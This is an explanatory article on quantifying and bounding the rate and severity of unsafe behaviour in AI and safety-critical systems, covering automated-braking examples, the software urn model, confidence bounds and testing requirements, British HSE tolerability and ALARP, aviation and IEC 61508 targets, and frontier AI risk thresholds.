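# Bounding the rate and severity of unsafe behaviour in AI systems under uncertain conditions

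## What does it mean to claim that unsafe behaviour is rare enough?

AI systems that work in the open world, such as driverless cars, medical image classifiers and chatbots, receive inputs that nobody can list in advance, so their developers cannot check every one. Developers usually know that the system will sometimes behave unsafely, but they can try to show that it does so rarely enough, and with limited enough harm, for regulators and the public to tolerate it. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with the software that controls aircraft and shuts down nuclear reactors, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. They present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

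Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "unacceptable" allows some risk, so a safety claim has to state a limit. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) adopts a definition of a claim from the standards body ISO, which the statement "it is safe" does not meet. Under this definition, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property and also limits the uncertainty about whether the property stays within them.

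### Turning "it is safe" into a claim

In automated braking, a car detects an obstacle ahead and brakes without the driver. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) studies a deliberately simple version. A car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road that occasionally has stationary objects on it. A perception program estimates the distance to the nearest object many times a second, and when the estimate falls below a threshold, the car brakes as hard as the road surface allows.

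Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), needs 30 metres to stop, and brakes when the estimated distance drops below 50 metres. At ten estimates a second, the program has ten chances to detect the object as the car goes from 50 metres away to 30. If all ten estimates are too high to trigger braking, the car will hit the object.

The engineers must first decide what counts as a failure, or an instance of the unsafe behaviour. A missed object is the obvious candidate, but braking for nothing is dangerous too. Vaicenavicius and colleagues leave false braking out of their simple model, and they note that a car stuck in an endless sequence of braking and reversing would therefore count as safe, though it would be useless. They add that on a real road an unnecessary stop can injure passengers or cause a collision from behind. The trucking magazine Land Line (2026), in *NHTSA: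 Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, reports 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle on the road, in some cases to a complete stop in the travel lane.

The US rule for cars and light trucks, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, covers both failing to brake and braking unnecessarily. The car must not touch the vehicle ahead or the pedestrian mannequin, and in the false-activation test it must not brake by 0.25 g or more beyond what the driver's own braking would produce. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, because a system that brakes on weaker evidence misses fewer obstacles but also brakes more often for harmless things such as shadows. Carmakers have raised this objection to the standard. In a Reuters report that Boursorama published as *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder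 aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the head of their trade association predicts that, without substantial changes, the standard will make cars with automatic braking unpredictable and erratic to drive.

A count of failures also needs a unit of exposure, such as a kilometre, an hour or a conversation, and a description of the conditions. The conditions in which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain. For the braking system, they are a type of road, a speed and a region. Chatbots rarely have an equivalent. Habli observes that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying a context, which makes the likelihood of harm much harder to predict.

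Finally, the claim needs a level of confidence and a tolerable threshold, which is the highest failure rate or level of risk that the responsible body accepts. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a threshold of one collision per 100,000 km as an illustration. A full, testable claim for the braking system might then be that on straight, dry, single-lane roads in the named region, at 72 km/h, the car hits fewer than one stationary object per 100,000 km on average, and that the evidence supports this at 95% confidence.

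Under Standard No. 127, a car passes or fails on a test track, but we cannot infer from a pass how many collisions per kilometre to expect.

### Failure rates and failures on demand

Engineers express how often a system fails either as a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, or as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when called upon once. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives a standard example of each. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency acts only when something goes wrong, so its requirement was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. Flight-control software works continuously, so its requirement is a rate, for example 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour.

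Automated braking fits either description, and the two are easy to connect:

collisions per km = obstacles per km × probability of missing an obstacle

Vaicenavicius and colleagues split their claim into two bounds, one on how often a car encounters a stationary object and one on how often its perception program misses such an object. If road statistics show fewer than one object per 100 km, and tests show that the program misses fewer than one object in 1,000, then the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per km, or one collision per 100,000 km. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the bound on the collision rate holds with at least 95% confidence, because the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is no more than the sum of their error rates.

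The second factor is the probability that all ten estimates miss the object. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case and use 0.001, the probability that a single estimate misses it. Multiplying the ten probabilities would give 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, but this would be valid only if the misses were independent. They almost certainly are not, since whatever hides an object in one camera frame will probably hide it a tenth of a second later.

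The formula also shows why a probability of failure on demand means little on its own. The same car will have ten times as many collisions on a road with ten times as much debris.

### Failure, hazard and harm

A failure does not always cause harm, meaning injury or damage. In the braking example, the failure is that the car has not begun to brake by the time it is 30 metres from the object. The car is then in a hazard, a state from which harm can follow. In the simplified model, a collision always follows because the object never moves and nobody steers. On a real road, the driver might swerve, or the obstacle might be a deer that runs off. Habli's example of a hazard is a system that misclassifies a "slow down" sign in fog. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the car, the road and the people on it.

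A claim can therefore set its limit at different points along the chain, and the numbers will differ. A bound on harm is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to test than a bound on missed objects because it also needs evidence about everything that happens after the miss.

Engineers commonly define risk as the expected harm, E[H], where H is the harm over a unit of distance or time, such as deaths per kilometre. E[H] is the average of H, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The safety requirement becomes E[H] < ε, where ε is the tolerable threshold. Vaicenavicius and colleagues simplify further by counting collisions, so a bump at walking pace counts as much as a crash at full speed.

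Two systems can have the same expected harm but differ greatly in the severity of a single event. Suppose one braking system causes a fatal collision every 10 million km on average, killing one person each time. Another has a fault that strikes the whole fleet at once, every billion km on average, and kills 100 people. Both have an expected harm of 10⁻⁷ deaths per km, but a regulator might reasonably treat them very differently. Their test results would probably differ too. Over 500 million km, the first system would cause about 50 deaths, while the second would have about a 61% chance of causing none. Limiting the severity of a single event takes separate methods.

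### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

Littlewood argues that a deterministic program can have a probability of failure, even though software does not wear out and the program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. The uncertainty lies in how the program is used. Nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive, so nobody knows when the program will next fail.

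The chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* makes this precise with a picture from elementary probability. Each ball in an urn stands for one run of the program and carries the number of the input. The ball is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it does not. Nobody repaints the balls, which is the deterministic part. Chance enters with the draw. In symbols, with P(i) as the probability that input i turns up in use, and f(i) equal to 1 if the program fails on it and 0 otherwise:

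probability of failure on demand = Σ P(i) × f(i)

The probabilities P(i) form the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations a system encounters in use. The profile adds frequencies to the operational design domain, which lists only the permitted conditions.

Suppose the braking program detects everything except a grey mattress on grey concrete, which it misses every time. The same code then has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0005 in a region where one obstacle in 2,000 is such a mattress, and 0.02 in a city where one in 50 is. Littlewood therefore insists that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that tests must draw their cases in the same proportions as real use.

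Counting faults is no substitute for measuring the failure rate. Littlewood cites an analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems, which found that about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults barely changes the failure rate.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how reliably the classifier labels the inputs in each cell, and weight the results by the operational profile. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), the same group warns that searching for inputs that defeat a classifier can waste effort on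 cases that hardly ever occur in use. The formula also covers programs that make random choices, as most chatbots do when they pick their words, if f(i) is the chance of failure on input i.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the urn model assumes a constant probability of success, which real software rarely has. They describe a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 successful runs, causing the next run to fail. Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Standards also differ. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not let developers infer a failure rate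 from the rigour of the development process.

These examples show that an "input" has to include everything the outcome depends on, such as the contents of memory and the date. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* acknowledges this by requiring every run to start from the same state. It also requires somebody to recognise every failure correctly, which is difficult for chatbots because a grader (a model or person that labels each output as a failure or not) can be wrong. So the objection counts against careless uses of the urn model more than against the idea that a program has a failure probability. It still matters a good deal in practice, because engineers may not know everything the outcome depends on.

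### Randomness, ignorance and confidence

Suppose the engineers knew that the braking system misses exactly one obstacle in 1,000. They still could not tell which one it will miss, because of randomness in the world, or aleatory uncertainty. In practice they also do not know whether the true figure is one in 1,000 or one in 100. This ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence can reduce it. In *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the chance of failure on a randomly selected input is aleatory, and an assessor who cannot know that chance has to work with an epistemic probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think that much of the doubt about safety claims is epistemic, so they expect expert judgement to remain part of the process.

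Confidence levels account for ignorance of the true rate, but indirectly, and people often misread them. Engineers compute an upper confidence bound from data, using a procedure whose result is at or above the true rate in a stated share of repetitions. If the braking system handles 3,000 randomly drawn obstacles without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure is about 0.001. A system with a true failure probability of 0.001 would get through 3,000 obstacles without a miss only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a worse system would do so less often.

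After a clean test, the probability that the claim "below 0.001" is true depends on how many of the designs tested were good, so it need not be 95%. Suppose a company tests 1,000 designs on 3,000 obstacles each. Ten are good designs, with a failure probability of 0.0005, which satisfies the claim. The other 990 are bad designs, with a failure probability of 0.002, which does not. A good design has a 22% chance of finishing without a failure, so about 2.2 of the ten will do so. A bad design has only a 0.25% chance, but with 990 of them, about 2.4 will also finish without a failure. Only about 48% of the designs that pass therefore satisfy the claim. If half of the 1,000 designs had been good, the figure would have been about 99%.

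The procedure worked as intended in both cases, since it wrongly cleared any given bad design only about once in 400 tries. To calculate the probability that the claim is true, the engineers also need a prior, which is a probability distribution they assign to the unknown failure rate before seeing the test data.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

A claim can be wrong because the engineers had too little data. Their results on three thousand obstacles might have been luck. A confidence level measures this risk, and more testing reduces it.

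The estimate can also be wrong because the data came from the wrong situations, in which case more testing may not help. If the company tests its braking system in the region where one obstacle in 2,000 is a grey mattress, more driving there will bring the estimate closer to 0.0005, but when it sells the car in the city, the true figure is forty times higher. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes the statistical uncertainty in the evidence, which confidence intervals capture, from the completeness and relevance of that evidence. Daniels and Tudor point to the Ariane 5 accident, where a seemingly small change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software.

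The test conditions in Standard No. 127 show how easily such a gap can arise. Testers use a dry, even surface and clean sensors, with no rain or fog, and run the tests involving a lead vehicle in daylight. The standard defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, so the tests as a whole leave out most of dusk.

Automatic emergency braking has struggled even within these limits. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, proposed to move the main compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031, and CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited test results showing problems at high speeds and in low light. The tests provide no evidence about performance outside the limits. Land Line reports that truck drivers have told regulators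 that the shadow of an overpass can set off their automatic brakes. Standard No. 127 does not apply to heavy trucks, but its tests for cars exclude driving beneath bridges, signs or other overhead structures, so a car with the same fault could pass every run.

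## Who decides what rate of harm is tolerable?

The threshold in the braking example, one collision per 100,000 km, was only an illustration. In established industries, regulators and standards bodies set the figure, and they usually start from risks that people already live with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. Most regulators appeared to have copied figures from another industry or country, and few had carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

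### The British framework

In 1986, the report of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, publish guidelines on the risks that nuclear power stations could impose on workers and the public. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. The document calls a risk tolerable if people live with it for some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it, and acceptable if they are content to leave it as it is.

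HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the approach to industrial risks in general. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

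The ALARP duty therefore matters more in practice than the upper limits. Its legal meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner of a mine or plant must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

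Suppose 100 people living near a plant each face a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death from it, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent 100 × 1/40,000 × 20 = 0.05 deaths on average. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes the benefit worth £50,000. The owner may still have to fit the valve if it costs £100,000, twice the benefit, but could reasonably refuse if it costs £5 million, a hundred times the benefit. The law is less clear about costs between these figures. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says that the ratio of cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate can be anything upwards of 1, depending on how likely and how severe the harm is. HSE also notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to take into account.

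HSE has a separate limit for disasters. If a major industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people, the risk is intolerable. This figure comes from the case of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

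### Targets for aircraft and safety equipment

HSE's main limits apply to a person, who may face many hazards at once, but engineers need limits for a particular machine. Civil aviation sets these by pairing the severity of a failure with a permitted frequency. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, defines the classes in words. The last column gives the figures that engineers conventionally attach to them.

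| Severity | Possible effects | Permitted frequency | Per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote: several times across many aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: never expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

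The FAA introduced numerical limits in 1982 to make sure that the growing number of safety-critical systems on aircraft did not make catastrophic accidents more likely. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of 10⁻⁹ as follows. All the systems on an aircraft together should cause less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 100 is an assumed round number, so an aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the limit for every one of them and still have ten times the intended accident rate.

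A low probability is also not enough by itself. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element may fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure its failure would not be catastrophic.

The electronics standard IEC 61508 groups its targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Daniels and Tudor reproduce each level's bands for failures on demand and failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
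|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by working back from a tolerable risk. Suppose a reactor vessel in a chemical plant overheats once every ten years on average and will kill its operator unless an automatic shutdown works. If the tolerable risk of the operator dying this way is 1 in 20,000 per year, the shutdown may fail at most once in 2,000 demands (0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005), which falls in SIL 3.

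### From a system target to a learned component

Most systems that contain a neural network also contain ordinary hardware and other sensors, so the network is allowed only a share of the system's permitted failures. Engineers often work out this share with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident or failure back to combinations of causes.

In the braking example, the car may fail to brake for at most one obstacle in 1,000. Suppose the engineers now add radar to the camera:

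```
Car fails to brake for an obstacle       at most 0.001
|
+-- OR
    |
    +-- Brakes or wiring fail            0.0001
    |
    +-- Neither sensor detects it        0.0009
        |
        +-- AND
            |
            +-- Camera program misses it
            |
            +-- Radar misses it
```

Either branch under "OR" is enough to cause the failure, so their probabilities together must not exceed 0.001. Both events under "AND" have to happen, so the engineers multiply:

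P(neither detects it) = P(camera misses it) × P(radar misses it, given that the camera has)

The target for the neural network that processes the camera's images depends heavily on the rest of the car and on whether the sensors fail together. If the car as a whole may miss at most 0.09% of obstacles and has no radar, the camera program may miss only 0.09%. If the car also has a radar that misses 3% of obstacles, and its misses are independent of the camera's, the camera program may miss 3% as well, because 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. But if the obstacles that the camera misses also tend to be hard for the radar, so that the radar misses 30% of them, the camera program may miss only 0.3%.

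Raw accuracy cannot show whether a component is good enough. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) contrast a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles with an error rate of about 1% for leading image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of test images. These figures are not directly comparable because one is a rate per hour and the other a rate per image. Goldman and Tsotsos also acknowledge that many classification errors would do no serious harm or that other parts of the car would catch them.

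*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a neural network looks for stop signs. A missed sign counts against the target only if the component also fails to mark its answer as doubtful. The target allows this for fewer than 0.2% of signs. Part of that allowance is reserved for signs outside the intended conditions, such as those the car meets after crossing from Germany into France. If such signs make up 0.05% of the total and the network might miss all of them, the allowance for signs within the intended conditions falls to about 0.15%.

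### Why standards hesitate to give software a number

Standards bodies have been more willing to set failure rates for hardware than for software. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, while software fails because of mistakes in its design, known as systematic faults. The aircraft software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for how developers specify, write and check their code. It leaves out methods of predicting failure rates because the available methods, in words that Daniels and Tudor quote, "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

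Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by pointing out that, in nearly 30 years, investigators had not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on software that was developed to the standard but failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, the requirements were wrong. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because its software kept the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying until both main landing-gear legs registered weight. The specification called for this behaviour, so the software would have passed a test against it.

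Kläs and colleagues reply that systematic faults still contribute to the whole system's failure rate. IEC 61508 sets a target for the complete safety function, so engineers who count only random hardware faults towards it are in effect assuming that the software never fails. This assumption is especially weak for neural networks, which very probably still contain faults after checking. Developers also cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so the aviation approach of checking code against requirements is harder to apply.

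The argument shows that software contributes to the failure rate, but not that engineers can always measure how much. Littlewood himself concluded with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993 that nobody could confirm an extremely low failure rate before a great deal of operational use. Engineers can test for a target of 0.2% of stop signs, but testing for 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take billions of hours.

### As safe as a human driver

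Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers. Kläs and colleagues list a "positive risk balance" among the criteria from which engineers could derive a target. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used the phrase in 2017, when it argued that governments should license automated cars only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a stricter comparison, with "careful and competent human drivers".

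A safety benchmark based on human performance depends on which humans it uses. Suppose drivers as a whole have four injury crashes per million km, while careful and competent drivers have two. A driverless car with three would crash less often than the first group but more often than the second. The comparison also has to cover the same roads and weather, which makes measured crash rates harder to use.

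Even a fair comparison may not settle what the public will tolerate. HSE observed in 1992 that traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain without deterring anyone from using the roads. But it also found that people tolerate much less risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it. A pedestrian has not chosen to share the road with a driverless car, and might reasonably expect it to be safer than a human driver.

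A target based on improving on the status quo can also be too low. Kläs and colleagues imagine a warning system for a hazard that previously had none. Even a warning that often fails is better than none, so the system would easily meet this target. They would therefore have developers show separately that they have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly set capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues contrast this with a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds,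 and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

A model of how harm could occur connects the risk threshold to the capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. If experts expect one serious attempt every ten years, the AI model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The company would then estimate what level of capability gives an attacker this much help and set the capability threshold there. If there is actually an attempt every year, an AI model at that level would add ten times the risk the regulator allowed.

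Nobody can reliably estimate the risk from an AI system. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company whose system exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or regulator, or commission further tests.

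*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still most often use capability thresholds to express the risk they accept. Some, including Meta and OpenAI, link these thresholds to general scenarios of harm, but the scenarios mainly show that the harm is possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance. A model crosses one of this developer's cyber thresholds if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which doesn't specify how much harm or how likely it is.

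The EU does not require developers to define acceptable risk as a probability. Its AI Act requires safety measures for the most capable general-purpose models to take account of the severity and probability of the risks. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to deciding in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They normally do this with tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and adding estimates of risk is optional.

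Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, or how much risk it adds to a baseline. As with driverless cars, the result depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers choose different ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each can justify being reckless by expecting the others to be.

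### Hidden values and uneven risks

Critics object that a numerical threshold makes a value judgement look like a technical fact. Somebody has to decide how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Existing thresholds vary widely, which supports the objection. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the annual probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹. The highest figure is for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain and the lowest is for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These differences in scope may explain part of the 100,000-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

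Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model. A company without a stated threshold still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders cannot see what it is. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable after the fact, but it gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate the individual steps towards a harm, so that none controls the final figure.

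Another objection is that an average doesn't show who bears the risk. If an activity kills one person a year in a population of a million, the average risk is 1 in a million, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. But all of that risk might fall on 1,000 people living next to the site, who would each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year. HSE's limit for individual members of the public, 1 in 10,000, would rule this out however much everyone else benefited.

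Such limits work only if regulators know whose risk to check. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, yet some landlords skipped simple safety checks and put their tenants in much greater danger. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responded with firm enforcement despite the low average risk.

HSE also holds that the final judgement about a risk belongs to the people who bear it, and that society should make such judgements through public discussion and representative institutions. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set AI risk thresholds. But they point out that frontier AI could cause harm anywhere in the world, and no national regulator is accountable to everyone who might be harmed.

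## How much failure-free testing does a claim need?

Once a regulator has set a threshold, engineers can calculate how much testing is needed to show that a system meets it. The calculation is simplest when the system never fails during the test.

### The basic formula

Suppose the braking program misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. It detects any one obstacle with probability 1 − p, so it detects all n obstacles in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that p is below some value p₀, the engineers need a test that a program with p = p₀ would pass no more than 5% of the time. Writing α for this permitted error (here 0.05), they need

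(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p₀) ≤ ln α. Since ln(1 − p₀) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀)

When p₀ is small, ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀, so n is about −ln α / p₀. That is about 3/p₀ clean trials for 95% confidence and 4.6/p₀ for 99%.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one trial an hour |
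|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

The last column also applies to systems that run continuously, if each hour of running counts as a trial. To show that an aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in 10⁹ hours, engineers would have to run one copy for about 340,000 years without a failure. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more testing, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much.

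The chemical plant's automatic shutdown, which may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, would need about 6,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence. A similar table in IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, requires 30,000 for any SIL 3 system because it uses the strictest value in the band.

Engineers can also start from a finished test and calculate the bound, which is 1 − α^(1/n). *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) does this for a system that uses language models to turn plain English into a formal engineering notation. About half of the 604 test cases passed an automatic check on the first attempt, and all passed after rounds of correction. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a case never passes is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/604), or about 0.5%. This bound applies only to cases drawn from the same mix of four models.

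### When the test turns up failures

If the braking program misses k of the n obstacles, the engineers look for the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time. This value is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, and it solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summing over j = 0, 1, …, k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials fail. When k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = α, the formula for a test with no failures.

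When failures are rare and trials are many, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer more simply. If m = np is the expected number of failures, the equation becomes

e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = α

| Failures seen | Value of m at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

The upper bound on the failure probability is m/n, where n is the number of tests and m depends on how many of them failed. With one miss in 3,000 obstacles, m is 4.7 and the bound is about 0.0016. A claim of 0.001 would need about 4,700 obstacles with one miss or 6,300 with two. For a system that runs continuously, n is the number of hours.

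A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good systems. The good designs in the earlier example, with a failure probability of 0.0005, had only a 22% chance of passing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses the number of test cases to limit the chances of both passing a bad system and failing a good one. If the engineers use 19,500 obstacles and allow up to 12 misses, a program with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 still passes only about 5% of the time, while one at 0.0005 passes about 80%.

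The engineers also have to fix these numbers before they start. Suppose they plan for 3,000 obstacles, extend the test to 4,700 if they see one miss, and extend it again to 6,300 if they see two. Each bound is correct for a test of that length, but a program with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 now has three chances to pass, and it will do so about 9% of the time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that AI systems be certified against a publicly fixed failure rate, with the sample size calculated in advance. Another solution is to use a wider bound that remains valid whenever the engineers decide to stop, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) do in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*

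### Waiting a million years

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of calculation to systems such as flight control. Its example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. This is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the last row of the table for clean tests. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

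Even then, they would learn little from a single failure. If they set the pass mark so that 95% of systems meeting the target would pass, more than half of those with ten times the permitted failure rate would pass too. Waiting for the third failure would cut that share to about 1%, but the test would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Testing faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day, and engineers can test ten inputs a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same target falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control program already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, which leaves little room to speed up testing. Checking whether each answer is correct can also take longer than producing it.

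Engineers normally fix faults as they find them, so they can use reliability growth models to extrapolate from how quickly a program is improving. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after engineers removed one bug to 0.0008 after they removed six. At ten inputs a second, the target for a ten-hour mission is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it.

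They would first have to find those bugs, and the later ones hardly ever cause a failure. For the six programs in the experiment, the expected wait for the last bug alone ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures are also right only if a trend fitted to a few early bugs holds across many further orders of magnitude, which nobody could check.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

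### What a long clean run predicts

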